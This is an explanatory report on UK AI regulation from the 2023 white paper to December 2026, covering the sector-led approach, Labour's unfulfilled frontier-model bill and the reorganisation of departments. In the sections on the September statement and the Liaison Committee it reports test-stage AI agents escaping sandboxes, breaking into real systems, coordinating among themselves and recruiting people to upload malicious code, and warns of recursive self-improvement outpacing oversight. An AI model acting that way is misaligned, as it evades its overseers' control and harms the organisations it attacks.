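# UK AI regulation since the 2024 general election: foundation models and the sector-led approach

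## Foundation models and the British way of regulating them

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Under its sector-led approach, existing regulators each oversee AI in their own field, guided by common principles that have no legal force. The data protection regulator oversees how AI systems use personal data, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices, and the financial regulators oversee AI in banks and insurers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this approach in 2023. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 has kept it, despite promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

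The sector-led approach suits AI that does one job in one industry, but it fits foundation models less well. A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that firms can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. The European Union's legal term "general-purpose AI model" means much the same thing as "foundation model". A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. In its 2024 papers, the British government often called roughly the same group "highly capable general-purpose AI".

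### From the developer to the person affected

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of how a foundation model can pass through several companies before it affects a job applicant. A company outside Britain trains a foundation model on biased records of past hiring. A British software firm, Quantum Talent Technologies, uses the model to build a tool that shortlists job applicants from their application forms. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys the tool off the shelf and rejects Ms Smith for a job that she is clearly suited to. The recruiting manager cannot give her a satisfactory explanation, so she files a discrimination claim, and the investigation shows that the tool discriminates.

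The foreign company is the developer, which trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. It picks the training data, can test for bias before release, and can retrain the model afterwards. It may keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it may publish the trained parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run and the developer cannot recall. The developer cannot easily foresee every use that other people will find for the model.

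Quantum Talent Technologies has a narrower set of choices. It can train the model further on its own data, write the instructions the model works under, check the shortlists for bias, or change supplier. It usually cannot inspect the data from which the model first learned. (The government's glossary counts any firm that adapts or combines models as an "AI developer", which would include this one. The narrower sense, the company that trains the foundation model, is the more useful, because so much of the later argument turns on that company.)

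Count Your Pennies is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product, service or decision. It can decline to buy the tool or have a person read the rejected applications, but it has no access to the model's inner workings. Ms Smith cannot change anything herself. She can ask questions, complain and sue, but only if she knows that software sifted her application, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people often do not know.

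The UK government explained that the law commonly places liability on the last organisation in the chain, here the accountancy firm. Liability may reach the toolmaker, one step up, if it counts as the employer's agent under equality law or has agreed by contract to abide by that law. A negligence claim may succeed against any organisation in the chain that has breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. Some laws, however, apply only to organisations based in Britain, so the developer, two steps up and abroad, may face no claim even though it was best placed to remove the bias. In the government's view, this leaves some harm that nobody has a strong reason to prevent, and makes businesses hesitate to buy AI because they will be blamed for that harm.

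A hypothetical case cannot show how often this happens, but this one involves nothing more unusual than a foreign developer and a buyer without technical staff. Two years later, after taking evidence, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded more bluntly that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers who have fewer resources and less chance of spotting the danger.

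### What a regulator is

A regulator in British law is a body that statute makes responsible for certain matters, known as its remit. Statute also gives it powers to act on those matters, such as demanding information, inspecting, fining or prohibiting. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for instance, can order unsafe medical devices off the market under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. If a regulator acts outside its remit or powers, a court can strike down the decision.

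Ministers therefore cannot give a regulator new powers over AI companies by publishing a policy paper. Either Parliament must pass an Act, or ministers must make secondary legislation, which sets detailed rules under a power that an existing Act gives them. Both Houses must approve these rules where the affirmative procedure applies. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains one such power, over AI safety and particularly illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not yet used it, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Parliament's select committees are groups of members who take evidence, question witnesses and publish recommendations, but they cannot make law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is a select committee with members from both Houses.

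### The white paper of March 2023

The sector-led approach took its present form on 29 March 2023 in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which is a formal statement of policy that the government puts before Parliament. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their remits:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible should keep assessing the risks for as long as a system is in use.
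- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: at each stage of a system's life it should be clear who answers for it.
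- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

The government chose not to put the principles into law, at least at first. It argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow its own response when the technology changed. After a trial period, it expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This is a light duty, because a regulator must show that it took the principles into account but may conclude that its field needs no action. Even so, the government kept the option of not introducing the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. The fifth principle also gave no one a new right or route to compensation, so Ms Smith would still have had to rely on the Equality Act 2010.

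The government had decided to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, because it saw risk as depending on the context in which a system is used. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even inside a power station, and a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. A regulator that knows the sector can tell these cases apart and can also weigh the harm of not using a useful tool. The government thought a new AI regulator with authority across every sector would cause confusion and clash with the experts already in place. Avoiding blanket rules for particular technologies also meant that nobody had to write a legal definition of AI that might soon be out of date.

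This reasoning is sound for most AI. It works less well when the danger comes from the model itself, because a defect in a foundation model can spread quickly to every product built on it. Each sector regulator then has to deal with the same defect separately, at the point furthest from its origin. The UK government conceded that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", but still considered specific action on foundation models premature. It also thought it was too early to change liability, because too much responsibility would hamper innovation if placed on developers and discourage adoption if placed on businesses that use AI. It went no further than floating the idea of monitoring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

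The white paper gave a group of central support functions inside government the job of watching for problems that fell between regulators' remits. They were to check whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look ahead for new risks, and help regulators interpret the principles in compatible ways. They would also guide businesses and the public, track foreign rules, and support "sandboxes", schemes in which firms develop new products with a regulator's advice or under its supervision.

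One of their tasks was to find out what stopped regulators from applying the principles. The UK government named three possible obstacles, which correspond to three different meanings of "regulatory gap".

A gap in remit is a risk for which no regulator is responsible. British road safety law, for example, relies on licensing human drivers, so nobody is clearly responsible for software that drives. A gap in power arises when a regulator is responsible for a risk but lacks the legal powers to address it. Some regulators told the government that they had no statutory basis even for considering the five principles. A gap in means arises when a regulator has the remit and the powers but lacks the staff, money or knowledge to use them. The government's own research, for example, found that regulators were short of technical expertise in AI. Money and recruitment can close a gap in means, but closing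 the other two generally requires a change in the law, such as the bill on self-driving vehicles that the government brought to Parliament.

### The response of February 2024

The government consulted on the white paper, received 409 written replies, and published its response on 6 February 2024. In it, the government committed £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools for dealing with AI. It also wrote to 14 bodies, including the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Health and Safety Executive, and asked each to publish its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. It encouraged them to describe the AI risks in their field, what they were doing about those risks, whether they had the necessary skills, and their plans for the next twelve months.

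The sum was modest, about £700,000 for each of those 14 bodies if split evenly. The government had not decided how to divide it, but meant to favour regulators with less AI expertise. Over the same period, the government expanded its own AI capacity faster. Its central AI team grew from around 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of that year, including staff at the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models by agreement with their developers.

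The UK government promised only to review possible gaps in regulators' remits and powers. Most of those who answered the question agreed that a duty to have due regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates. Around a third wanted further targeted legislation, and were particularly concerned about regulators' powers to investigate. Nearly a quarter pointed out that a duty would achieve little without more resources. The government left the principles without legal force and said it would keep the matter under review.

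The larger change was in the government's view of the most capable models. A year earlier it had called specific action premature. Now it wrote that the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the field, while their systems were the least covered by existing regulation and posed some of the greatest potential risks. It argued that one flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in several sectors, such as healthcare and recruitment, but no single regulator covers the model. Existing rules mostly apply to the organisations that deploy it, which may be unable to detect or repair the flaw, so duties on the developer might work better. The government did not claim that developers were wholly beyond the law, since data protection, competition and consumer law could already apply to some of what they did.

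The UK government did not expect voluntary promises to be enough indefinitely. Leading companies had published safety policies and agreed to government testing around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but the government accepted that they were competing hard to release more capable systems and that "commercial incentives are not always aligned with the public good". It outlined possible binding rules, which would apply only to the few developers whose models crossed a threshold based on training compute and tests of dangerous capabilities. The rules could cover risk management, corporate governance, openness about training data, and steps against misuse or bias.

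The commitment was conditional, however. The government would consider legislating only if it judged existing safeguards and legal powers inadequate and doubted that every relevant company would honour its voluntary commitments. It also had to have identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk, and to be confident that new rules would not unduly dampen innovation or competition. Each condition is reasonable on its own, but together they are hard to meet. They came with no date or measurable trigger, and the government alone would decide whether they were satisfied.

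### Election day, 4 July 2024

When Britain voted on 4 July 2024, the five principles still had no legal force and no regulator had a statutory duty to consider them. There was no AI regulator, and developers of frontier models submitted them for government testing voluntarily. Existing regulators could act against a developer only where a law written for another purpose applied. The Conservatives had promised an update by the end of the year on new responsibilities for developers, but the election came first. Labour's manifesto, as Rough records, offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By then both parties accepted that such rules would probably be necessary, but the Conservatives wanted to understand the risks better before introducing them.

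## From a promised law to no law, July 2024 to December 2026

In one sentence of its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. It did not give a timetable, define which models counted as the most powerful, or list what their developers would have to do. According to Rough, the regulation was meant to ensure that the companies built their models safely. The pledge was narrow, since such a law would bind a few developers and leave the sector-led approach in place for everyone else.

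The new government repeated the commitment more cautiously on 17 July 2024 in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out to announce their plans for the coming session of Parliament. Ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. They published a list of about 40 bills with the speech, but none was an AI bill. Governments use this list to claim parliamentary time, so the rules for developers had none reserved.

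Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, made the most definite promise on 6 November 2024, when he told a *Financial Times* conference that the government would legislate the following year. The bill would make legally binding the voluntary testing agreements that AI companies had made around the summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. It would also turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Kyle thought the agreements were working, so his bill would have changed their legal force more than their content.

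Governments usually consult before introducing a bill like this, and ministers said several times that they would. Newspapers expected proposals before Christmas 2024, but none appeared. In February 2025 a government spokesperson was still promising a consultation "in due course". Without one, Labour never put forward a definition of a frontier model, a threshold or a penalty for anyone to criticise. The Conservatives' outline of February 2024, which included thresholds for training compute and dangerous capabilities, remained more detailed than anything Labour had published in government.

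### Growth first: the decisions of 2025

On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to take them forward. Most were about building more data centres, making public data easier to access, and getting public services to buy and use AI. In his Commons statement, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, Kyle presented the plan as part of the government's effort to grow the economy and rebuild public services, an ambition he said shaped its approach to AI. The Prime Minister also emphasised productivity and skills in his foreword to *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published a year later.

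The plan did not cancel the promised bill. On regulation, it dealt mainly with the existing regulators, and the government committed to working with them to improve their capabilities. That could leave them better equipped, but it gives no one new powers over companies that train frontier models.

On 11 February 2025, Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 countries signed, including France, India and China, but the United States also refused. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Taken at face value, this objection suggests that the government wanted a tougher document, which would have been compatible with a bill on frontier models. The American objection was the opposite, with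 Vice-President JD Vance telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, Downing Street said it was not aware of the American reasons. The declaration was not legally binding, so refusing to sign it did not change British law.

Kyle changed the plan for the bill in the first half of 2025. In June the *Guardian* reported that he now intended a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. The change followed a long dispute between the two Houses, in which peers repeatedly tried to add protections for authors and musicians to a separate data bill. Handling the subjects together made some sense because the same companies were involved in both. But it also tied a short bill about a few developers, which both main parties had expected to need, to a quarrel between two industries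 that the government had failed to settle. The new timetable delayed any law by at least another year.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle on 5 September 2025. On 18 September, during President Trump's state visit, the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They agreed to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy and to have their AI testing bodies work together. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal. The published text did not commit Britain to giving up a bill.

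Under Kendall, the department's answers to Parliament defended the existing approach. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, explained in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 23 February, that AI was a general-purpose technology with many applications, so "the vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use (Narayan, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of the sector-led approach, but it does not address Labour's manifesto promise, which was to make rules for the small remainder. A government can believe both that health regulators should oversee a hospital's scheduling software and that a frontier developer needs duties of its own.

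On 20 May 2026 the Secretary of State was asked in the Commons about responsible AI development, and Narayan again replied for the department. According to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary proceedings, he named three policies: expertise inside government through the AI Security Institute, an industry of firms that check AI systems for customers, and "robust regulation at the point of use". None of these requires a developer to do anything before it releases a model. The next MP to speak raised scientists' warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats.

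### The 2026 session

The King's Speech of 2026 did not lead to the law that ministers had promised in 2024. In October 2026, Rough traced the promise to the manifesto and the first King's Speech, mentioned no renewal of it in the second, and noted that the government had introduced no legislation on the subject. The closest measure was the unused power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called for a cross-sector AI bill "now", based on principles and outcomes. His bill would have been much broader than Labour's pledge, covering the people who use AI and the people whose work is used to train it. On 23 June, in an exchange on global governance recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that Britain was working through international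 partners, the G7 and the United Nations because AI was a global technology.

On 16 July, two years after the first King's Speech, another peer asked directly about AI legislation. In a reply that Westminster Brief also reproduces, the minister named one bill, the "regulation for growth Bill", and said its purpose was to make sure that regulation "drives the growth we need". For the risks of advanced models, the minister pointed to the AI Security Institute.

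### Ministers' reasons and reports of American pressure

Ministers gave several reasons for having no bill. In early 2025 they said they were still refining their proposals. By the summer they wanted a wider bill that included copyright, and from 2026 they stressed regulation at the point of use and international cooperation. Each reason has some merit, but they are not consistent, because refining a bill implies accepting the need for one, and relying on regulation at the point of use does not necessarily imply that.

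In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A spokesperson said the government remained committed to legislation. The report is a credible account of what people in the party believed, but it does not record an American request for the delay.

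The dates fit more than one explanation. Kyle made his promise the day after Trump won the presidential election, so the result alone did not deter him. The bill had already missed its expected date when Trump took office, which could reflect a changed political calculation or slow drafting. The investment announced in September 2025 came too late to explain either the first delay or the decision to widen the bill, although ministers may well have had the prospect in mind. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the technology agreement over trade disputes, including Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards.

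Britain also depends on American cooperation for testing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute once again had access to major American models before release, which implies that it had lost that access for a time. ITPro gave no reason for the interruption. The official announcement that day, carried by the Emirati news agency WAM in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), credited work with developers and the American government. Although the episode cannot explain a delay that began in 2024, it suggests why a British minister might hesitate to risk a dispute over a bill, since the government's knowledge of frontier models depends on companies that answer to another government.

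### Andy Burnham's government and the September statement

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table and moved his post to the Cabinet Office in a wider reorganisation of departments. Burnham later told MPs that he had needed some persuading to grant the seat. That same month, human supervision failed to stop OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, from escaping a test environment and breaking into the machine-learning company Hugging Face. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update on several recent AI issues, beginning with the escaped agents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

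The government set out its position three days later in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to both Houses on 7 September. Narayan described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported over the summer. Agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to reach, and set up channels to coordinate with one another. In one case, hundreds of agents did so over several days. Some had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. Narayan added that all the incidents arose during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some agents had been told they were in a simulation and, according to Narayan, went on believing it after they reached the real internet.

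He attributed the incidents to the developers running very capable models without strong enough controls. He said that existing good practice advised by the National Cyber Security Centre, together with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also reported that the organisations whose systems the agents entered had all met their own countries' cyber security standards.

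Together, these findings make a stronger case for duties on developers than Narayan made from them. If known precautions would have stopped the agents, and some of the world's best-funded laboratories did not take them, publishing more advice may not be enough. If the victims were already complying with their own standards, raising those standards puts the burden on the wrong side, or at least on only one side. A defender of the government could reply that the incidents were embarrassing enough to make the companies take the precautions anyway, and that a statute drafted hastily that summer might have written the wrong technical requirements into law.

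Narayan announced £115 million in government funding for two programmes. One is on AI biosecurity, which covers the use of AI to make or defend against biological threats, and the other is to equip the government to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said he would consider whether to clarify or strengthen protections for autonomous systems through three cyber security instruments: an assessment framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, and technical guidance. He did not promise a bill on AI developers. The only bill he mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already introduced by the government, which places duties on essential services such as hospitals and power suppliers.

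Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the minister on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in *The Times*. He wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a bill possible without committing the government to one.

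### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Narayan was less guarded at Labour's annual conference, where he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

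John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating English law. A developer needs permission to train on copyrighted work, and getting it for enormous datasets is costly. But a developer that trains without permission will usually face a civil claim from the copyright owners rather than prosecution, so the law falls short of a ban.

The argument would not address the purpose of Labour's promise even if Narayan had the law right. The companies Labour promised to regulate train their most powerful models abroad and sell access to them in Britain. A rule that discourages training in Britain does not affect how safely an American company tests a model in California, or whether British customers can use it. It was also odd for a minister to present obstacles to training as a safety measure while the government was spending heavily to attract AI development to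 Britain.

### The speech of 12 October

Two weeks later, however, Narayan promised in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026): "We will use every power at our disposal. We will legislate wherever necessary." This was the Burnham government's strongest statement on legislation up to then. But it named no bill and left the government to decide what was necessary, much as the Conservatives had done in February 2024.

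Narayan opened the speech by saying that laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and presented the AI Security Institute as one. The comparison is a good one, but it supports the case for legislation at least as well. An Act of Parliament created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter factories and enforce the rules, whereas the AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no right of entry.

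Narayan also asked the developers to listen when their own scientists warned of severe dangers, to investigate unexpected behaviour, and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Tech.eu reported that the measures announced that day included exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from new AI risks, and working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government was also looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Later sections cover the clause on AI agents that came out of the debate on the bill.

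Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the government would only "consider", "explore" and "look at" its measures, with no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even incident reporting, the most modest proposal, might be required only of the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack. Her criticism was fair, judging by the text of the announcement.

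In October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package that included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget later added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcements may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total. The spending still bears on the government's sincerity, because it was prepared to pay for protection against frontier AI well before it was prepared to impose duties on the companies making it.

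### The Liaison Committee, 30 November

The most serious official warning came from the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. At his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, he read out passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The government published the letter the same day.

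The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that the practice was accelerating. If it went far enough, AI systems might build more capable successors without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quoted them as saying that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They found significant limitations in current safety techniques, and no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* summarised another passage as saying that signs of recursive self-improvement might be available only after it had begun.

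Their central judgement was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read the qualification aloud, and it deserves as much attention as the warning. The letter carries weight because it comes from experts who test unreleased models, but it is a forecast of developments that nobody has yet observed.

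Burnham also disclosed that a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, had probably involved AI. Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, reported that he based this on the speed and nature of the activity officials had observed. The department had taken services offline as a precaution, payments were continuing, and investigators had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

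This account was provisional, as investigations were still under way and Associated Press (2026) noted that the authorities had not determined who was responsible. Burnham did not say which AI tools the attackers had used, which matters for policy. A duty on developers to detect misuse might have helped if the attackers used a commercial model through its developer's own service, but it would have done little once a model was public if they ran an open-weight one on their own machines. In that case, the remedy would be better defences.

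Burnham then set out four "guardrails", on which he wanted international agreement. In the account given by 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, they were:

- Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
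- Public benefit: AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hoped to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and have G20 leaders sign it at their November 2027 summit. He accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, so the AI Security Institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

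The guardrails on transparency and independent checks are close to what a British law on frontier developers would contain. A statute could require a company to report a serious incident within a set number of hours, or to admit an inspector. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not propose to write either guardrail into British law, so both remained voluntary in Britain. A G20 agreement alone would not change that, because the group's declarations have no legal force and each member would have to pass its own rules.

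The compact also needs the American government, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. An international agreement is still worth seeking, since a model trained in one country can cause harm in another. But if the British government delays domestic duties until there is a consensus that includes the United States, it may wait a long time, and Burnham did not explain why the duties could not come first.

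His domestic promises were narrower. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of cyber defences across government. The government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which regulates data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also amend the bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The department that was attacked might therefore remain outside the bill, even though the attack had prompted much of the discussion.

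None of this committed the government to a law on frontier developers. The Cyprus Mail, previewing the hearing, reported that Burnham had acknowledged the existing approach "might not always be sufficient" as AI became more capable. That goes further than anything Narayan had said about the sector-led approach in February, and it leaves room for legislation.

In the following days, King Charles was to hold a session on AI principles at the palace, and a National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. By early December no bill on frontier developers had appeared. Labour has until the next general election, due by August 2029, to keep its manifesto promise.

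## Which departments and regulators are responsible for AI

As of December 2026, three departments share AI policy, and a larger number of regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields. Until summer 2026, the lead department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak created in 2023. It ran AI policy, online safety and the AI Security Institute.

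### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT on 20 July 2026, his first day as prime minister. The government gave its reason two days later in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet: technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services. Its duties went to three places:

- The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). It took on science, research and support for innovative firms, along with AI policy and the AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres.
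- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took telecoms, online safety, disinformation and the Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services.
- The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute.

DBIST also gained the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office. Penketh points out in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that this unit administers the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers, including those of AI companies.

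The government's reasoning resembles the case for the sector-led approach and has a similar weakness, because a problem with a foundation model may not be any one department's responsibility.

City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, promised the Lords "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework". The trade bodies techUK and Startup Coalition had already warned Burnham against the change. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and that Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, called the decision "a big mistake". Hogarth's warning deserves attention because testing frontier models depends on a small number of specialists whom AI companies would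 gladly hire.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quoted Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government think tank, on DSIT's low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in key areas. The Institute noted that most of DSIT's functions were returning to where they had been before 2023. It also warned that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity, new IT and salary alignment are included, though this is a general figure and not an estimate for this change.

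The transition was slow. In early August, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams were going. The press had published a list, but Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* quoted her as saying it "remains unconfirmed". The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a joint letter to the committee from the three ministers on 8 September, seven weeks after DSIT was abolished.

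### The AI minister, the taskforce and the Cabinet committee

Kanishka Narayan is the minister responsible for most AI matters. He is a minister of state, one rank below a secretary of state, and holds his post jointly in DBIST and the Cabinet Office. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member, whereas DSIT's secretary of state was one and had technology as her main job. His departments are headed by Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, and Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, but his Cabinet Office role puts him closer to the Prime Minister.

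His official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists responsibilities in both departments. In DBIST he is responsible for AI policy, semiconductors, the national computing resource for researchers, and the adoption of AI by businesses. In the Cabinet Office he is responsible for AI strategy, the AI Security Institute, and public sector adoption. The government has not explained how AI "policy" differs from AI "strategy". Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* placed AI regulation within DBIST's wider remit, which fits the profile. But a bill on frontier developers would also involve the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office and might affect online safety, which is in DCMS. Narayan could coordinate between DBIST and the Cabinet Office himself, but he has no post in DCMS.

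He also leads the AI Taskforce, a unit at the centre of government that directs and carries out its AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as the taskforce's chair. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the taskforce as a whole reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. The taskforce is modelled on the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The announcement gave it the job of transforming public services and promoting growth, but no explicit role in making frontier models safe.

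The AI Security Institute also moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its directors now have closer access to the Prime Minister, and Burnham's use of their letter in November suggests that he listens to them. The move also puts the body that looks for dangers in AI beside one meant to spread its use. Ministers could have separated the two, as Peter Kyle intended when he promised in 2024 to put the institute at arm's length from government.

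Burnham set up the AI Cabinet Committee on 30 November 2026. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who take decisions for the whole Cabinet, so this one could settle a disagreement between DBIST and DCMS over an AI bill. 10 Downing Street described its purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", but did not name any members other than Burnham or set out terms of reference. The committee can decide what the government will propose, but it cannot add to a regulator's powers or order a regulator to investigate a company.

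### Cyber security

Which minister is responsible for cyber security is less clear. In June 2025, Starmer moved responsibility for the security of government and public sector systems from the Cabinet Office to the Government Digital Service in DSIT (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). That responsibility presumably moved with the service to DCMS a year later, but the Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention cyber security.

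Narayan's profile does not list it either, although he promised in September to consider strengthening three cyber security instruments. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham assigned one review to that department and another to the Cabinet Secretary. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on protecting themselves, is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency for which the Foreign Secretary is responsible. An incident involving an AI agent could therefore concern at least four departments before any regulator.

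### The main regulators

The table gives the main legal basis for each regulator's work on AI and the strongest sanction it can impose. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is replacing the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with the Information Commission, which is led by a board instead of a single commissioner.

| Regulator | Field | Main legal basis | Strongest sanction |
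|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commission (successor to the ICO) | Personal data | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act 2018 | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop using data |
| Ofcom | Online safety, broadcasting, telecoms | Online Safety Act 2023; Communications Act 2003 | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; court orders to block a service |
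| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Conduct of financial firms | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Unlimited fines; loss of permission to trade |
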